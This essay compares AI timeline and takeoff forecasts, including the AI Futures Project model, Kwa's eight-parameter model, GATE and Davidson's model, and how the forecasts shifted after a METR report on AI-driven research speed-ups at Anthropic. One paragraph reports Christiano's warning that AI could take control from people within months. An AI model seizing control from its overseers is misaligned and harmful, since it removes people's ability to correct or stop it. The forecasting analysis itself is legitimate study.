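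With median settings, the new model moved the forecast for full automation of coding from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the change came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In the old model, ideas in effect didn't get harder to find. New estimates for the inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year. Most of the change therefore came from better modelling rather than from news about AI.

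Takeoff also became slower. In the median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months instead of eight. In practice, growing compute shortens this somewhat. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings still get faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model but get different takeoff forecasts, and AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to their estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo set this rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's rate in Kokotajlo's version, with nothing else changed, lengthens the step between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. With all of Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that the step would take less than three years. He raised this to 60% in his own forecast because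 the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

By August 2026, the group had found a better way to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project update starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. Going from an extra speed of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The August version also allowed for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

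### Kwa's eight parameters and GATE

Kwa thought the AI Futures model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to guesses about the time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built one with eight. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 99% of the tasks, each person counts as 100 people. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and compute contribute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is the logistic function,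 and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At a constant pace, the increase would take about 5.7 years and end in late 2031. In the full model, slower growth in compute after 2029 and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas push the date back, while AI's help with research brings it forward. The resulting median is mid- or late 2032.

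Kwa's gap is much bigger than Davidson's. In the middle of his range for v, going from 20% of research tasks to 99% takes about 25 million times the effective compute. At the fast end, it takes about 8,000 times, close to Davidson's best guess of 10,000. This assumption explains much of why Kwa's step takes more than twice as long.

Several of Kwa's other choices are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never does quite all of the work, and there is no extra progress from superhuman research taste. The model took only about 15 hours to build and write up, and its inputs are educated guesses. The date it predicts depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute each further step in automation takes. Even so, Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

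METR's later finding at Anthropic is hard to fit into the model. If AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, then with a mid-range α of 0.21 it must already be doing about 92% of the research tasks. Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January. With the exponent of 0.55 that he used in a later note, the figure is about 62%. Either labour matters more or automation has advanced much faster than Kwa assumed, and both possibilities suggest that 2032 is too late if Anthropic's progress is typical.

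GATE, a model from Epoch AI, estimates the compute needed for general intelligence much as Davidson's model does. It also includes the wider economy, where income from AI can pay for more AI. AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give general intelligence in 2034. GATE can keep running past the point where AI does all AI research, but Epoch AI doesn't claim that it describes that period well.

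| Model | Start line | End line | Main assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 10,000-fold gap; AI speeds up work on software and chips | About 3 years |
| GATE | Not a fixed capability level | General intelligence | Compute needed estimated from the brain; AI income pays for more AI | Arrives in 2034 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last | About 1 year |
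| AI Futures, Kokotajlo's settings | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Research taste improves quickly | About 1 year |
| AI Futures, Lifland's settings, December 2025 | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Research taste improves more slowly | More than 3 years |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI can do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks | 99% of AI research tasks | AI never does everything; compute growth slows after 2029 | 6.5 to 7 years |

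Kwa's seven years start well before AI can do all the coding and end before general intelligence. AI 2027's one year covers a different part of the process, so both figures could be right. Forethought's simulation starts later still, once AI has taken over all the research.

### The forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures group moved its forecasts by years because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after that report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better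 than the top experts will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
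| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February date comes from selecting a small group of unusually fast simulations, so it depends strongly on METR's estimate being right. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the predicted date later.

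The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. Even if AI's share of the total speed-up is exactly 80%, METR's range for that total means AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. A contribution of 1.2 times would not have been surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. The same post reports that Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027.

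### What forecasters expect, and why they disagree

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

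The participants then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how good AI would become at research. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely. They thought post-training was most likely to speed up and that faster growth in physical computing power was especially unlikely. The sample was tiny, and answers to some questions differed by several powers of ten.

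METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because the survey asked about a tripling rather than a doubling and compared progress with an earlier period. The two-year period also has to begin by the start of 2027 to count.

Most individual forecasts from November 2026 are for faster progress. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His new dates leave roughly one or two years for abilities to spread from AI research to every other field. Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves less than a year for this in many cases.

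Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two answers are consistent if he thinks AI research might soon speed itself up, but that the remaining work will otherwise take many years.

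Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board, gave some of the shortest timescales. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said the risk of such a takeover within three years was high. These are warnings about what could happen, not median dates for general intelligence. They are still striking because he was long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In 2017, his best guess was that each doubling of the world economy would take about half as long as the one before.

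Many people who worry about these risks think Christiano's shortest timescale is too short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them expect the most extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken at face value, points to extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

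Much of the disagreement is about returns to research. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly AI's research taste improves, and Kwa leaves out superhuman taste. If each improvement in taste makes the next one easier to find, a lab could go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, but if ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, the lab has to wait for more chips.

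The length of the wait then depends on compute. Kwa assumes that compute growth slows to 2-fold a year in 2030 and eventually to 1.25-fold. Faster growth would shorten the wait most in the slower scenarios, where AI can't accelerate research by itself. Revenue and investment matter for the same reason in Davidson's model.

Forecasters also disagree about how much data will limit progress. Erdil worries about a shortage of good data, which is a reason to expect a long wait even after research speeds up. Lifland moved his forecast for the automated coder later partly out of the same concern, because the AI Futures model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In 2025, Kokotajlo worried that AI still learned too little from each example and on the job. But he thought AI might greatly speed up research without solving either problem, and that the faster research would then solve them.

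The largest gap in the models is how well skill at AI research transfers to other work. The AI Futures model mainly describes how well AI does research, and its makers call their conversion from research skill to general ability very rough. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may therefore be right even if a forecast of general intelligence a few months later is wrong. Patel's change of mind rests partly on how fast AI has advanced in mathematics, where a computer can check the results.

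In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is much less capable in real work than the forecasts imply. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete within the two companies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company behind the shortest forecasts. But his evidence comes from real research work, which is what the models are meant to predict. If the gap keeps growing, the slower forecasts become more likely.

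Definitions can matter as much as any of these premises. In a 2023 survey cited by AI Futures Project, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The answers were 69 years apart, even though an AI that did every task better should be able to do every job.

### Who has been right so far?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

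Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted in 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had solved 94%.

This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' 8% from the 2025 survey and other forecasts that assumed slow progress. It is weaker evidence for the shortest new forecasts. Todd scored predictions that came true or failed within 18 months, many of them about benchmarks and revenue. AI improves fastest on work a computer can check, so people may have underestimated its benchmark scores more than its progress towards running a business or managing a long project.

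The misses are also closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones, because anyone who failed to foresee how well reinforcement learning would work was likely to underestimate progress in mathematics, coding and revenue. Forecasters have since had time to correct that mistake. The AI Futures group has already erred in both directions, with an April 2025 scenario that was too fast and an August 2026 model that was apparently too slow.

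In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners was about 22 months away. By Todd's rule for company leaders, which is only a rough guide for longer forecasts, it could take up to three times as long and arrive as late as September 2030. That is around Patel's date and ten years before Erdil's median for full automation. But the rule comes from predictions about the next six months, and nobody has yet been able to test it on a forecast of general intelligence.
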